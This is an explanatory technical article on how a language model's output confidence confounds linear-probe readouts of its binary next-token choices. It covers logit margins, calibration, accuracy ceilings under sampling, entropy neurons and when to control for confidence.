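# Output confidence as a confound in probing a language model's binary next-token decisions

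## Readouts, binary next-token decisions and output confidence

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and turns the last list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers use probing to study the intermediate lists. They freeze the model, record these numbers on many inputs, and train a small predictor, called a probe or readout, to recover some property from them, such as the topic of a text or the answer the model is about to give. When the property concerns the model's own next token, the model's output probabilities already carry information about it, so they can serve as an alternative to the probe.

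Suppose a model answers two-option questions with A or B. A researcher records its activations at layer 16 of 32, just before it answers, and trains a linear probe on them to predict which letter it will choose. The probe correctly predicts the model's answer on 83% of held-out questions. If the model answers A on 80% of these questions, always guessing A would be 80% accurate without using the activations, so the probe's accuracy may not mean that the model has settled on an answer by layer 16. The accuracy alone also doesn't show whether the model was nearly certain of its answers or close to 50/50.

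The case is hypothetical, but similar results are common. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained linear probes to predict which option each of two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, would choose on multiple-choice tests. The probes' accuracy was often above 90%.

### From hidden states to token scores

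Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model has a vector of activations at every token position, usually a few thousand numbers long, and each layer adds an update to it, based partly on information from earlier positions. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. For example, the model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has 29 hidden states of 2,048 numbers each at the last position of a question, counting the input to the first layer. Researchers often probe that position because the model has processed the whole question but has not yet generated any of the answer.

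After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. If h is the normalized state and w_A is the row for token A, then A's logit is the dot product z_A = w_A · h. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

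The logit lens applies this final map to a hidden state from a middle layer. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, demonstrates it on the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the lower layers shown, the top tokens are vague completions such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. At even lower layers, the lens can return gibberish because those layers arrange information differently from the last one. A trained probe avoids this problem by fitting a separate direction at each layer.

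(The word "readout" has a second use that can trip up a reader. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026) it means the unembedding matrix, and the linear probe is a separate measurement on the same hidden state. In most probing work the readout is the probe.)

### Logit difference, margin and confidence

A binary next-token decision is a point in a text where the next token is effectively one of two candidates, such as A or B, yes or no. The logit difference is

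Δ = z_A − z_B.

Its sign gives the preferred token, and its size regardless of sign, |Δ|, is the margin. To turn Δ into a probability, ignore the rest of the vocabulary and ask how the model divides its probability between the two candidates. The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ),

where σ is the logistic function. Output confidence is the share that goes to the preferred candidate, whichever it is:

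c = max(p, 1 − p) = σ(|Δ|).

The last step holds because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x).

| Δ | p (share for A) | c | Preferred token |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | B |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | A |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | A |

Both scores are dot products with the same vector h, so Δ = (w_A − w_B) · h. The model's decision is therefore a linear function of its final hidden state, with weights w_A − w_B that require no additional training.

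When answers run to several tokens, *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option and takes the gap between the two highest averages as the margin. With two options of one token each, this margin equals |Δ|.

### Training and scoring a probe

For a label with two values, a linear probe computes q = σ(w · h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. Training adjusts w and b until q is high on cases with one label and low on cases with the other. The language model's weights stay fixed. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses probes of this form, fitted on 90% of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested on the other 10%.

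The test cases have to be new because w has so many entries. A linear rule with 2,048 weights can separate almost any labelling of a few hundred cases, even a random one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compresses each hidden state to 16 numbers and rotates through five splits so that every question serves once as a test case. It fits the compression on the training questions alone, which keeps information about the test questions out of the probe.

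Accuracy, the share of test cases the probe gets right, is the most familiar score, but it needs to be compared with the best constant guess, as the 80% rule above showed. Many studies prefer AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If a probe for correctness gives two right answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance level is 0.5, even when one label is much more common than the other. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all four would not change it.

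A high score on either measure shows that a linear rule can recover the label from the hidden state. Testing whether later layers use that rule's direction requires intervening on the hidden state.

### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Output confidence c is defined for a single decision without using the correct answer, while accuracy is measured by comparing a set of decisions with the correct answers. A model can therefore have c = 0.95 for A on a question where the answer is B, and the definition of c allows a model to make such errors consistently.

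Calibration describes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. They found that a 110-layer image classifier's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while a small five-layer network's was close to its accuracy. The usual summary of such mismatches is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

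Some authors reserve the word "confidence" for the probability that an answer is correct. In the terms of *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a quantity like c is raw material for estimating that probability. It can mislead because an answer token may be very likely given faulty reasoning before it.

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a positive number T, so that confidence becomes σ(|Δ|/T). Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a margin of 2.20 and therefore a confidence c of 0.90, and gets 75 right. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points. With T = 2, the margin shrinks to 1.10 and confidence falls to 0.75, which matches the accuracy. The sign of Δ does not change, so the model still prefers the same token on every question and its accuracy stays at 75%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered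 Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a preferred choice. Researchers choose T using a separate set of questions with known answers.

Scaling by a single temperature also preserves the ranking of the questions by margin, so the AUROC of c as a predictor of correctness stays the same. Calibration and ranking are different properties. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

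Temperature is more commonly used in text generation, where users set it by hand to make the output more or less random. At T = 1, the model draws tokens according to its original probabilities. Close to zero, it nearly always produces the most probable token. At T = 2, it produces a candidate with an original two-way share of 0.90 in only 75% of the draws between the two. The arithmetic is the same as in the calibration example, but here temperature changes the model's behaviour. Mattei and Loureiro report from earlier work that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but that both reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and chain-of-thought reasoning can make their calibration worse.

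### Other quantities that go by the name of confidence

Suppose A has probability 0.30, B has 0.10, and the remaining 0.60 is spread over thousands of other tokens. Two-way confidence is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, while the top probability in the full vocabulary is 0.30. A paper could correctly report either number as "confidence". If one of those other tokens, such as a sentence-opening "The", had probability 0.35, the model's most probable continuation would not be an answer, but two-way confidence would still be 0.75. Two-way confidence is much easier to interpret when reported with the total probability of the two candidates, which is a rather low 0.40 here.

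Measured calibration can depend heavily on whether confidence is defined as the raw probability of the predicted label or as its share of the total probability on the valid labels. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed expected calibration error both ways for five small models. Over 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the two versions differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B-Instruct on a two-class sentiment task, the same outputs had an error of 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the normalized one.

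The probe's output q, a number between 0 and 1, also gives a confidence, max(q, 1 − q), which can differ from the model's. For example, a probe may return 0.97 for A on a question where the model's own p is 0.55. The 0.97 depends on how cleanly the training cases separated, how strongly the fitting procedure penalized large weights, and what the researcher trained the probe to predict. Park and colleagues trained a probe to predict the right answer on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the option it favoured matched Qwen2.5's choice on only 61.8% of the questions.

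Finally, one can ask the model how confident it is. Its reply is also generated text and is only loosely related to the token probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points, and exceeded the models' average token-probability confidence by 25 to 60 points. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested six summaries of the answer tokens' log-probabilities on a Gemma 3 model and found that together they explained about 10% of the variance in the model's stated confidence.

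Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then showed them the answer again and had them either commit to it or abstain. In four models that answered without written reasoning, the ratings were mediocre at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53 to 0.65, against 0.62 to 0.80 for calibrated token confidence) and better at predicting the later decision to commit. After Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token confidence could account for, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). But in models that reason at length before answering, stated confidence identified correct answers better than token confidence did in four of seven comparisons, probably because one token's probability captures little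 of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning.

### Three labels for a readout

The meaning of a readout depends on the label it predicts, and three labels are in use for binary decisions. The greedy choice is the candidate with the higher probability, so the sign of Δ determines it. The sampled choice is the candidate the model draws at random, with probability p for A and 1 − p for B. The correctness label records whether the choice matches the right answer, which requires an answer key from outside the model.

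If a model gives A a probability of p = 0.75 on a question whose correct answer is B, the greedy choice is always A, which is incorrect. Over many draws at T = 1, the sampled choice is A about three quarters of the time and B otherwise, so it is incorrect on some draws and correct on others. Every draw comes from the same hidden state, so no readout of that state can predict all of them.

Some studies train a probe to predict the right answer, rather than whether the model's answer is correct, and then compare the probe's accuracy with the model's. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) does this for yes/no questions about cause and effect. It measures how often a linear readout recovers the answer that the evidence supports, and how often the model's Yes and No probabilities favour that answer. Park and colleagues trained probes on the same hidden states to predict the right answer and the model's greedy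 choice. On TruthfulQA, their right-answer probe beat Llama 3.1's accuracy of 56.7% by 19.6 percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the probe beat the model by 0.2 points.

How to interpret the 83% in the opening case depends on the sampling temperature. If the researcher ran the model at temperature zero, "the model's answer" was the greedy choice. At any higher temperature, it was a random draw, and 83% could be close to the best any readout can achieve.

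## Why readout accuracy rises with output confidence

Readouts tend to predict a model's high-confidence choices more accurately than its low-confidence ones, and the reason depends on whether they predict the sampled or the greedy choice. Sampling makes the label partly random, and more so when confidence is low. The greedy choice isn't random, but at low confidence it depends on a small logit difference, so even a small error in the readout can get the sign wrong.

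### The ceiling on predicting a sampled choice

After the model computes p, the probability of A, a random number generator picks the token using p and nothing else from the model. If two prompts both have p = 0.60, A is equally likely to be picked on each, however much their hidden states differ. The sampled token is therefore independent of the hidden state given p.

A readout has to name A or B without knowing the draw. It is right with probability p if it names A and 1 − p if it names B, so on a single prompt it can't do better than max(p, 1 − p), which is the output confidence c. Over a set of prompts,

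accuracy ≤ E[max(p, 1 − p)] = E[c],

where E is the average over the set. Suppose 60% of the prompts have c = 0.98 and the other 40% have c = 0.60. The ceiling is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.828, and a readout reaches it by naming the greedy choice every time. On such a set, the opening example's 83% would already be at the ceiling.

The same limit holds for every layer, for nonlinear probes and for a predictor that sees the entire network, provided it uses only what exists before the draw. More training data can't raise it. (For a decision several tokens later the ceiling is usually lower, because the model samples the text in between as well.)

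The p in the formula must be the probability the sampler used. At a temperature of 2, confidences of 0.98 and 0.60 fall to 0.875 and 0.55, and the ceiling drops to 0.745. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before drawing, has the opposite effect. If it keeps only the top 90% of the probability, the model always produces the preferred token on the 0.98 prompts, and the ceiling rises to 0.84.

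A readout can also score slightly above the limit by chance. With n test prompts, the standard error of the best possible readout's accuracy is the square root of the average of c(1 − c), divided by the square root of n. For 1,000 prompts from the mix above, that is about one percentage point. A score of 0.84 would therefore be unremarkable, but 0.90 would be almost seven standard errors above the limit, which points to leakage, meaning that the readout had information about the outcome of the draw.

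Recording the state one position too late causes leakage. Once the model has written A, that token is part of its input at the next position, so a readout there only needs to detect the token. Filtering the data can have a similar effect. If a researcher samples five answers to each prompt and keeps only the prompts on which all five agree, then where c = 0.60, the unanimous answer is the greedy choice 88% of the time. This filtering alone can raise a readout's accuracy above the ceiling calculated from c.

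### An exact linear rule at the last layer

The greedy choice has no such ceiling, and at the last layer of many models a linear readout can predict it perfectly. Llama models and many others use RMS normalization just before the output layer. As *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) defines it, the operation divides each entry of the state by the root mean square of all the entries, then multiplies it by a learned gain. If x is the last state before normalization and g holds the gains, the normalized state has entries h_i = g_i x_i / RMS(x). Putting this into Δ = (w_A − w_B) · h gives

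Δ = (v · x) / RMS(x), where v_i = g_i (w_A,i − w_B,i).

RMS(x) is always positive, so Δ has the same sign as v · x. The model gives A the higher probability when v · x is positive and B when it is negative. The direction v is the difference between the two tokens' output vectors, adjusted by the gains, so it depends only on the model's weights. A last-layer probe that matches the greedy choice on every question is therefore only reproducing the output layer's comparison of the two tokens.

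GPT-2 and some other models use an older operation, LayerNorm, for which the rule isn't quite exact on the raw state. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists two steps that RMS normalization leaves out: LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned bias. The subtraction does no harm because it is linear. It also changes little in practice. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that the states of trained models have, on average, no component for it to remove. The bias makes the rule inexact because it adds a constant to Δ after the division, so the cut-off for v · x moves with the spread of the state's entries, which differs from prompt to prompt. Reading the state after normalization avoids the problem in both kinds of model.

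None of this carries over to earlier layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that theoretical results on linear structure in language models define the output as a softmax over products of the final state and the output vectors. The guarantees therefore apply only to the last layer, and the survey warns against using them to justify claims about earlier ones.

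The direction v is also not very useful there. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of models that stop computing early to save time, applied the output layer directly to intermediate states, and the resulting tokens had an acceptance rate of 0.003 to 0.014. A matrix fitted to translate those states for the output layer kept most directions at about their original size (median singular value 1.01) but shrank a few by a factor of up to 50.

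How a researcher defines the label can affect whether a trained probe finds a better direction at an earlier layer. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes for black against white stones scored 62–75%. Probes for the player's own stones against the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A multiple-choice model might likewise represent the content of its preferred option for several layers before the letter A or B is linearly readable.

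### Earlier layers as margin plus noise

At an earlier layer, a good readout produces a score that approximates the final Δ. Some of its error comes from the layers still to run. Each one adds an update to the state, and the earlier state only partly predicts what the updates will do to Δ. The rest comes from the probe's weights, which a finite training set leaves slightly wrong. A simple model lumps the two together:

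s = Δ + ε,

where s is the readout's score and ε is normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The readout names A when s is positive. If Δ is positive, it makes a mistake only when the noise is below −Δ, and the case of negative Δ mirrors this. The chance that it names the greedy choice is therefore

Φ(|Δ| / τ),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

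Take τ = 2. At a margin of 0.4, which corresponds to c = 0.60, the readout is right with probability Φ(0.2) = 0.58. At a margin of 4, or c = 0.98, it is right with probability Φ(2) = 0.98. Its accuracy over a whole test set depends on how many prompts of each kind the set contains:

| Share of prompts at c = 0.98 (the rest at 0.60) | Ceiling for sampled choices | Accuracy on greedy choices, τ = 2 |
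|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.676 | 0.659 |
| 60% | 0.828 | 0.818 |
| 90% | 0.942 | 0.937 |

All three rows use the same readout and differ only in their mix of margins. AUROC also depends on the mix. If the model prefers A and B equally often, the readout's AUROC is about 0.73 on the first mix and 0.91 on the second. The same readout can therefore score differently on two conditions with different margins, so comparing them requires some form of matching.

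The last two columns are close because sampling can be written in the same form. Drawing a token at T = 1 is equivalent to adding logistic noise with a standard deviation of about 1.81 to Δ and taking the sign of the result. A better probe or a later layer can reduce τ, but the sampler's noise is fixed. A readout of a sampled choice is affected by both. With τ = 2 and the 60/40 mix, a readout would score 0.82 against the greedy choice and 0.78 against the sampled one.

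The model also implies that the layer at which a decision first becomes readable can depend on the margins in the test set. Suppose a study counts a decision as readable once a readout reaches 80% accuracy. Decisions with a margin of 4 meet this criterion once τ is below 4.75, but decisions with a margin of 0.4 meet it only once τ is below 0.48. If τ shrinks with depth, a test set full of easy questions will make the decision appear many layers earlier.

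Layer-by-layer measurements in *Darkness Visible* (2026) loosely support this explanation. The paper applies the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a fitted linear correction at each layer, to a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens. The top token matched the next word of the text 9.0% of the time after the first layer, 19.0% after the seventh and 39.0% after the last. "Lincoln" was already the top continuation of "Abraham" after the first layer, while "second", in a text about the speed of light, took the lead only at the last layer. The support is only loose because the percentages measure agreement with the text rather than with the model's own final choice, and the two words are just illustrations.

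### When the noise model fails

Assuming normally distributed noise is convenient but not necessary. Accuracy rises with the margin for any noise centred on zero, provided the noise has the same distribution for every prompt. This condition is important, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

If the noise grows in proportion to the margin, accuracy does not rise with the margin. For example, a readout is right 84% of the time both with τ = 0.4 at a margin of 0.4 and with τ = 4 at a margin of 4. This could happen if a late layer multiplied an existing preference, which would enlarge Δ and the readout's error together. If the noise is instead larger at small margins, accuracy would rise more steeply than the formula predicts. This could happen if the model's answers to hard questions are determined mostly in its last few layers.

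Response bias can also make the model fail. Suppose a readout with τ = 2 is biased towards A, so that every score is 1 too high. At a margin of 0.4, it is right on 76% of the prompts where the model prefers A and 38% of those where it prefers B. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 57%, close to the unbiased figure of 58%. If the model prefers A on 80% of these prompts, the same readout is right on 68%, which greatly overstates its low-margin performance. At a margin of 4, the bias hardly matters, and accuracy is 99% where the model prefers A and 93% where it prefers B.

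A plot of accuracy against |Δ| on held-out prompts shows both problems if it has one curve for prompts where the model assigns A the higher probability and another for those where it assigns B the higher probability. If the noise were constant and there were no bias, the two curves would match and follow Φ(|Δ|/τ), with the same τ at every margin.

### Why certainty needs its own direction

So far the label has been the model's choice, which depends on the sign of Δ. If the model is more often right when it is confident, the useful quantity for a correctness probe is |Δ|, which forms a V when plotted against Δ, high at both ends and low in the middle.

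A linear probe that reads only the direction v can't produce a V-shaped curve. If three prompts have Δ = −4, 0 and 4, the model is equally confident on the first and third, but any score that rises with v · x puts those two at opposite ends and the uncertain prompt between them. If the model chooses A and B equally often and with equal accuracy, such a probe has an AUROC of about 0.5 for correctness. The probe does better when the model favors one answer. On a set where the model always chooses A, Δ and |Δ| are equal, so a probe for the choice is also a probe for confidence.

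A small neural network can compute |Δ| from v · x alone, but a linear correctness probe needs a second direction in the hidden state, along which the state moves the same way whichever candidate is ahead. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) gives evidence that linear directions of this general kind exist. It describes several that predict whether a model's output is correct, each sensitive to different data and tasks, and many nearly orthogonal to one another. Intermediate layers gave the best predictions. A direction that predicts correctness could reflect confidence, knowledge not reflected in the output probability, or both.

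Other experiments have looked for probability itself in the hidden state. A forum post, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, describes a quick test on Llama-3.2-1B. The poster fitted a least-squares linear map from the hidden state at each position of a text to the logit that the model had given that position's token when predicting it one position earlier. The map explained more than 60% of the variance in this logit in the second half of the model, except at the last layer.

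The token in question was already part of the input at the position where the poster read the state. The result therefore shows that the state retains linearly readable information about how strongly the model had favoured that token, which is different from confidence about a choice still to come. A single logit also doesn't measure confidence, because adding 5 to every logit in the vocabulary would change the target but leave all the probabilities the same.

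In a larger experiment, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained regressions on the hidden states of six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters to predict the average log-probability per token of the text so far. On unseen sentences from three grammar benchmarks, the regressions reached R² values of 0.51 to 0.73. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* also reports that adding the log-probability as an input to linear probes trained to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences did not consistently improve them. One likely reason is that the hidden states already contained the useful information in the log-probability.

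These targets also concern text the model has already read. Even so, the results make it risky to assume that a linear probe can't decode confidence merely because |Δ| is a nonlinear function of Δ.

### How the state's norm changes confidence

The formula for the last layer, Δ = (v · x) / RMS(x), shows how a model can change its confidence without changing its choice. Suppose a late layer adds a component to x at right angles to v. The product v · x stays the same, RMS(x) grows, and Δ shrinks without changing sign. If the addition doubles RMS(x), a margin of 4 becomes 2 and c falls from 0.98 to 0.88. This has the same effect as applying a temperature of 2 to that one prompt.

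Confidence depends on how much of the state's length lies along v and how much lies in other directions. The overall length has no effect, because doubling every entry of x doubles both v · x and RMS(x), and the normalization cancels the change.

Trained models contain neurons that work this way. Earlier researchers found neurons in GPT-2's last layer with large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. They called them entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains the mechanism. GPT-2 Small turns a state of 768 numbers into logits for 50,257 tokens, but about a dozen directions in the state barely affect any logit. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those directions, so they enlarge the state, and the normalization then scales down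 all the logits.

To test this, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens of text and measured the change in the model's prediction error. They did this once with the normalization scale free to adjust and once with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained when the scale was fixed. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In LLaMA2 7B, removing them changed the entropy of the output with minimal effect on the most probable token.

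One of these neurons seems to limit confidence when text repeats. GPT-2 Small's next-token predictions become much more confident when a 100-token passage appears a second time. When Stolfo and colleagues capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first appearance, output entropy during the second fell by up to 70%. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up by studying entropy neurons when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training.

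(Entropy covers the whole vocabulary, whereas c compares two candidates. The distinction often matters little for ranking predictions. When *One Size Does Not Fit All* used the top probability, the gap between the top two or the entropy to decide when a model could stop early, the acceptance rates were within about two percentage points of one another.)

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in text. Unlike entropy neurons, these could change the outcome of a close decision if one candidate is much more common than the other.

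Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They removed the normalization from GPT-2 models by dividing by a constant instead of each state's own spread, changing one block at a time and fine-tuning the model as they went. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages increased prediction error before the normalization was removed but had no effect afterward.

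The altered model was also overconfident. Its average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The entropy neurons probably don't account for all of the overconfidence. Fine-tuning alone weakened them in a control model that kept its normalization, and Baroni and colleagues think the rise in overconfidence is large enough to suggest other causes too.

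Changing the norm at the last layer doesn't affect a readout of the greedy choice, since v · x keeps its sign, but it does change the accuracy ceiling for a sampled choice, from 0.98 to 0.88 in the example above. The noise model also fails in this case, because two prompts can be equally easy to read at layer 16 and still end up with different margins if a late layer enlarges one of the states.

An entropy neuron's output could serve as the second direction that a linear correctness probe needs, because the amount it writes is a linear feature of the last state and lowers confidence in both A and B. But this can't explain why correctness probes succeed at intermediate layers, since these neurons act only at the end of the network.

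### A direct test with response uncertainty

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the relationship between uncertainty and probe performance in *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*. They used six datasets of names paired with a date or a location, such as 37,539 historical figures with their years of death and 39,585 places with their coordinates. For each name, they asked an instruction-tuned model the same question, such as "Return the death year of Cleopatra", about 20 times at temperature 1 and used the variance of the answers as the model's uncertainty.

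They then sorted the names by uncertainty and cut the list into overlapping segments. For Llama 3.1 8B, each segment had 6,000 names and started 1,000 names after the previous one. They trained a new linear probe on each segment to predict the true date or location from the hidden state at layer 25 of 32, and averaged its test performance over five random splits. Finally, they computed the rank correlation, across segments, between average uncertainty and the probe's R².

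The correlation was negative for every combination of model and dataset that could be tested. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, Spearman's coefficient ranged from −0.67 (news headlines, Qwen 2.5 14B) to −0.99. For Llama 3.1 8B on historical figures, it was −0.98. Two combinations could not be tested because the larger Llama and Qwen models gave nearly identical answers every time for most US places. The pattern held at sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1 and across four wordings of the question, but it weakened at more extreme settings.

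These coefficients overstate how much independent evidence there is. Neighbouring segments for Llama 3.1 8B share 5,000 of their 6,000 names, so their results will be similar. The historical figures yield about 32 segments, but only six with no names in common. The shape of the relationship also depends on the measure. On the three date datasets, the Pearson correlation with R² was −0.07 to −0.73 for variance and −0.89 to −0.99 for entropy.

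The study doesn't test either of the mechanisms above, because its labels are true dates and places, which don't depend on a random draw or on the sign of a logit difference. Missing knowledge would be enough to explain why accuracy rises with confidence here. If a model never learned when an obscure painter died, its answers will vary, and its hidden state will contain no date for a probe to find.

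Wang and colleagues instead propose that uncertain answers depend on more of the entries in the hidden state, which makes them harder to read with a probe. They used an attribution method to rank the entries by importance to Llama 3.1 8B's response, then set the less important ones to zero. On the least uncertain names, a probe performed almost as well with the top 20% of entries as with all of them. On the most uncertain names, it needed about 40%. They support their argument with a theoretical bound on regression error that grows with the number of relevant inputs. However, the bound is for lasso regression, which sets most weights to zero, and their probes used ridge regression, which does not.

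If the account is right and also holds for two-way decisions, a probe's weights would be harder to estimate on low-confidence prompts. In the noise model, τ would be larger where the margin |Δ| is small, so accuracy would rise with confidence faster than Φ(|Δ|/τ) does with a fixed τ.

The link was weaker in base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues found that a probe on the hidden state of these models could fit the true dates well, even though the models' answers were disorganized and often failed to address the question.

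## When output confidence is a confounder and when it is the thing measured

Readout accuracy rises with output confidence for several reasons, and whether a researcher should correct for this depends on the claim the accuracy is meant to support. Confidence creates a misleading association in some studies, but in others it is what the readout measures, so correcting for it would remove the effect being studied.

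Epidemiologists face the same choice when they decide which variables to adjust for. A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Age causes both grey hair and heart disease, so grey hair predicts heart disease without causing it. A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. For example, a salty diet leads to strokes by raising blood pressure, so blood pressure is a mediator. Adjusting for a confounder removes a misleading association, while adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, warns that researchers generally can't tell the two apart with statistics alone, because the data don't show which variable came first. They also need to know how the variables arise.

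Similarly, a probe's accuracy can be interpreted only relative to a declared control. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of detecting test questions in a model's training data, cites an earlier survey for this principle.

### Four claims and the causal relations behind them

The simplest claim is that a hidden state contains the choice. The state affects the choice only through the signed probability p, so p is a mediator, and controlling for it blocks the path from the state to the choice. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent case in epidemiology. If an exposure affects an outcome only through one mediator, adjusting for that mediator makes the estimated effect exactly zero. A researcher making this claim shouldn't control for confidence, but should report it next to the accuracy, because it determines how high the accuracy could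 be.

A stronger claim is that the hidden state contains information that the output doesn't. The label in this case is usually correctness. The probe's score and the model's confidence both depend on how hard the question is and what the model learned in training, and neither causes the answer to be correct. Suppose a correctness probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and confidence alone has 0.78. The probe may be mostly reconstructing the confidence. Because the claim compares the hidden state with the output, any test of it has to hold the output fixed, regardless of where confidence sits in the causal order. Comparisons between probes and confidence can go either way. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that hidden-state probes did better than output-based confidence on some calibration measures and worse on others.

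Researchers also use readouts to claim that a choice is more settled in one condition than in another. Suppose a readout at layer 16 predicts the model's answer on 90% of questions with a hint and 75% without one. If "settled" means that the model ends up strongly preferring one answer, the researcher wants to measure output confidence and can compare it directly, without a readout. If "settled" means that the preference forms at an earlier layer, output confidence is a confounder, because a hint that only increased confidence would also raise the readout's accuracy at layer 16. The researcher should then compare hinted and unhinted questions with equal output confidence.

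Even then, matching on confidence may discard part of the hint's effect, because the hint may enlarge the final margin by making the preference form earlier. Discarding that part can also make the effect look larger. In a simulation by Smit and colleagues, education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points in total, but by 13 points after adjustment for smoking. More education meant less smoking, which had offset most of the increase. Similarly, if a hint enlarged margins but made early layers harder to read, a matched comparison could show a large fall in readability even though overall accuracy had barely changed.

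The most ambitious claim is that a readout tracks a belief or a fact rather than the model's tendency to produce a token. What the model has learned about the fact pushes the margin Δ towards the right answer, while letter preferences, word frequency and the phrasing of the prompt push it in directions unrelated to the fact. Δ is therefore a common effect of the belief and everything else that influences the answer. The tendency to produce a token is a serious rival explanation for the readout's score, but holding Δ fixed is a poor way to rule it out, as a worked example below shows.

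### Signed p and unsigned c

"Controlling for confidence" can mean holding p fixed or holding c fixed, and these have very different consequences because c does not indicate which token the model prefers.

Once p is known, the model's state cannot improve predictions of the current choice, whether that choice is greedy or sampled. If a test finds that it does, the likely explanations are leakage or a p recorded at the wrong temperature.

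Fixing c still leaves the direction of the choice undetermined. Among questions with c = 0.75, split evenly between p = 0.75 and p = 0.25, a readout could predict the greedy choice anywhere from 50% to 100% of the time, and a sampled choice up to 75% of the time.

Correctness can still vary after controlling for either c or p, because p doesn't determine the right answer. The two controls differ if the model has a response bias. For example, a model might answer A too readily, so that at c = 0.75 its A answers are right 65% of the time and its B answers 85%. If it gives each letter equally often, a readout that detects only the letter has an AUROC of 0.63 for correctness, although confidence is the same on every question. Controlling for p removes this advantage. It is the better control for testing whether a state contains more information than the output, since the output already shows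 which letter the model prefers.

### Task difficulty as a common cause

Task difficulty fits the definition of a confounder more easily than confidence does. Easy questions produce larger margins and more right answers. They may also differ from hard ones in topic, length or wording, which a probe can often decode from the hidden state. A correctness probe could therefore score well by detecting that a question is about arithmetic with small numbers, without any information about how the model processed it.

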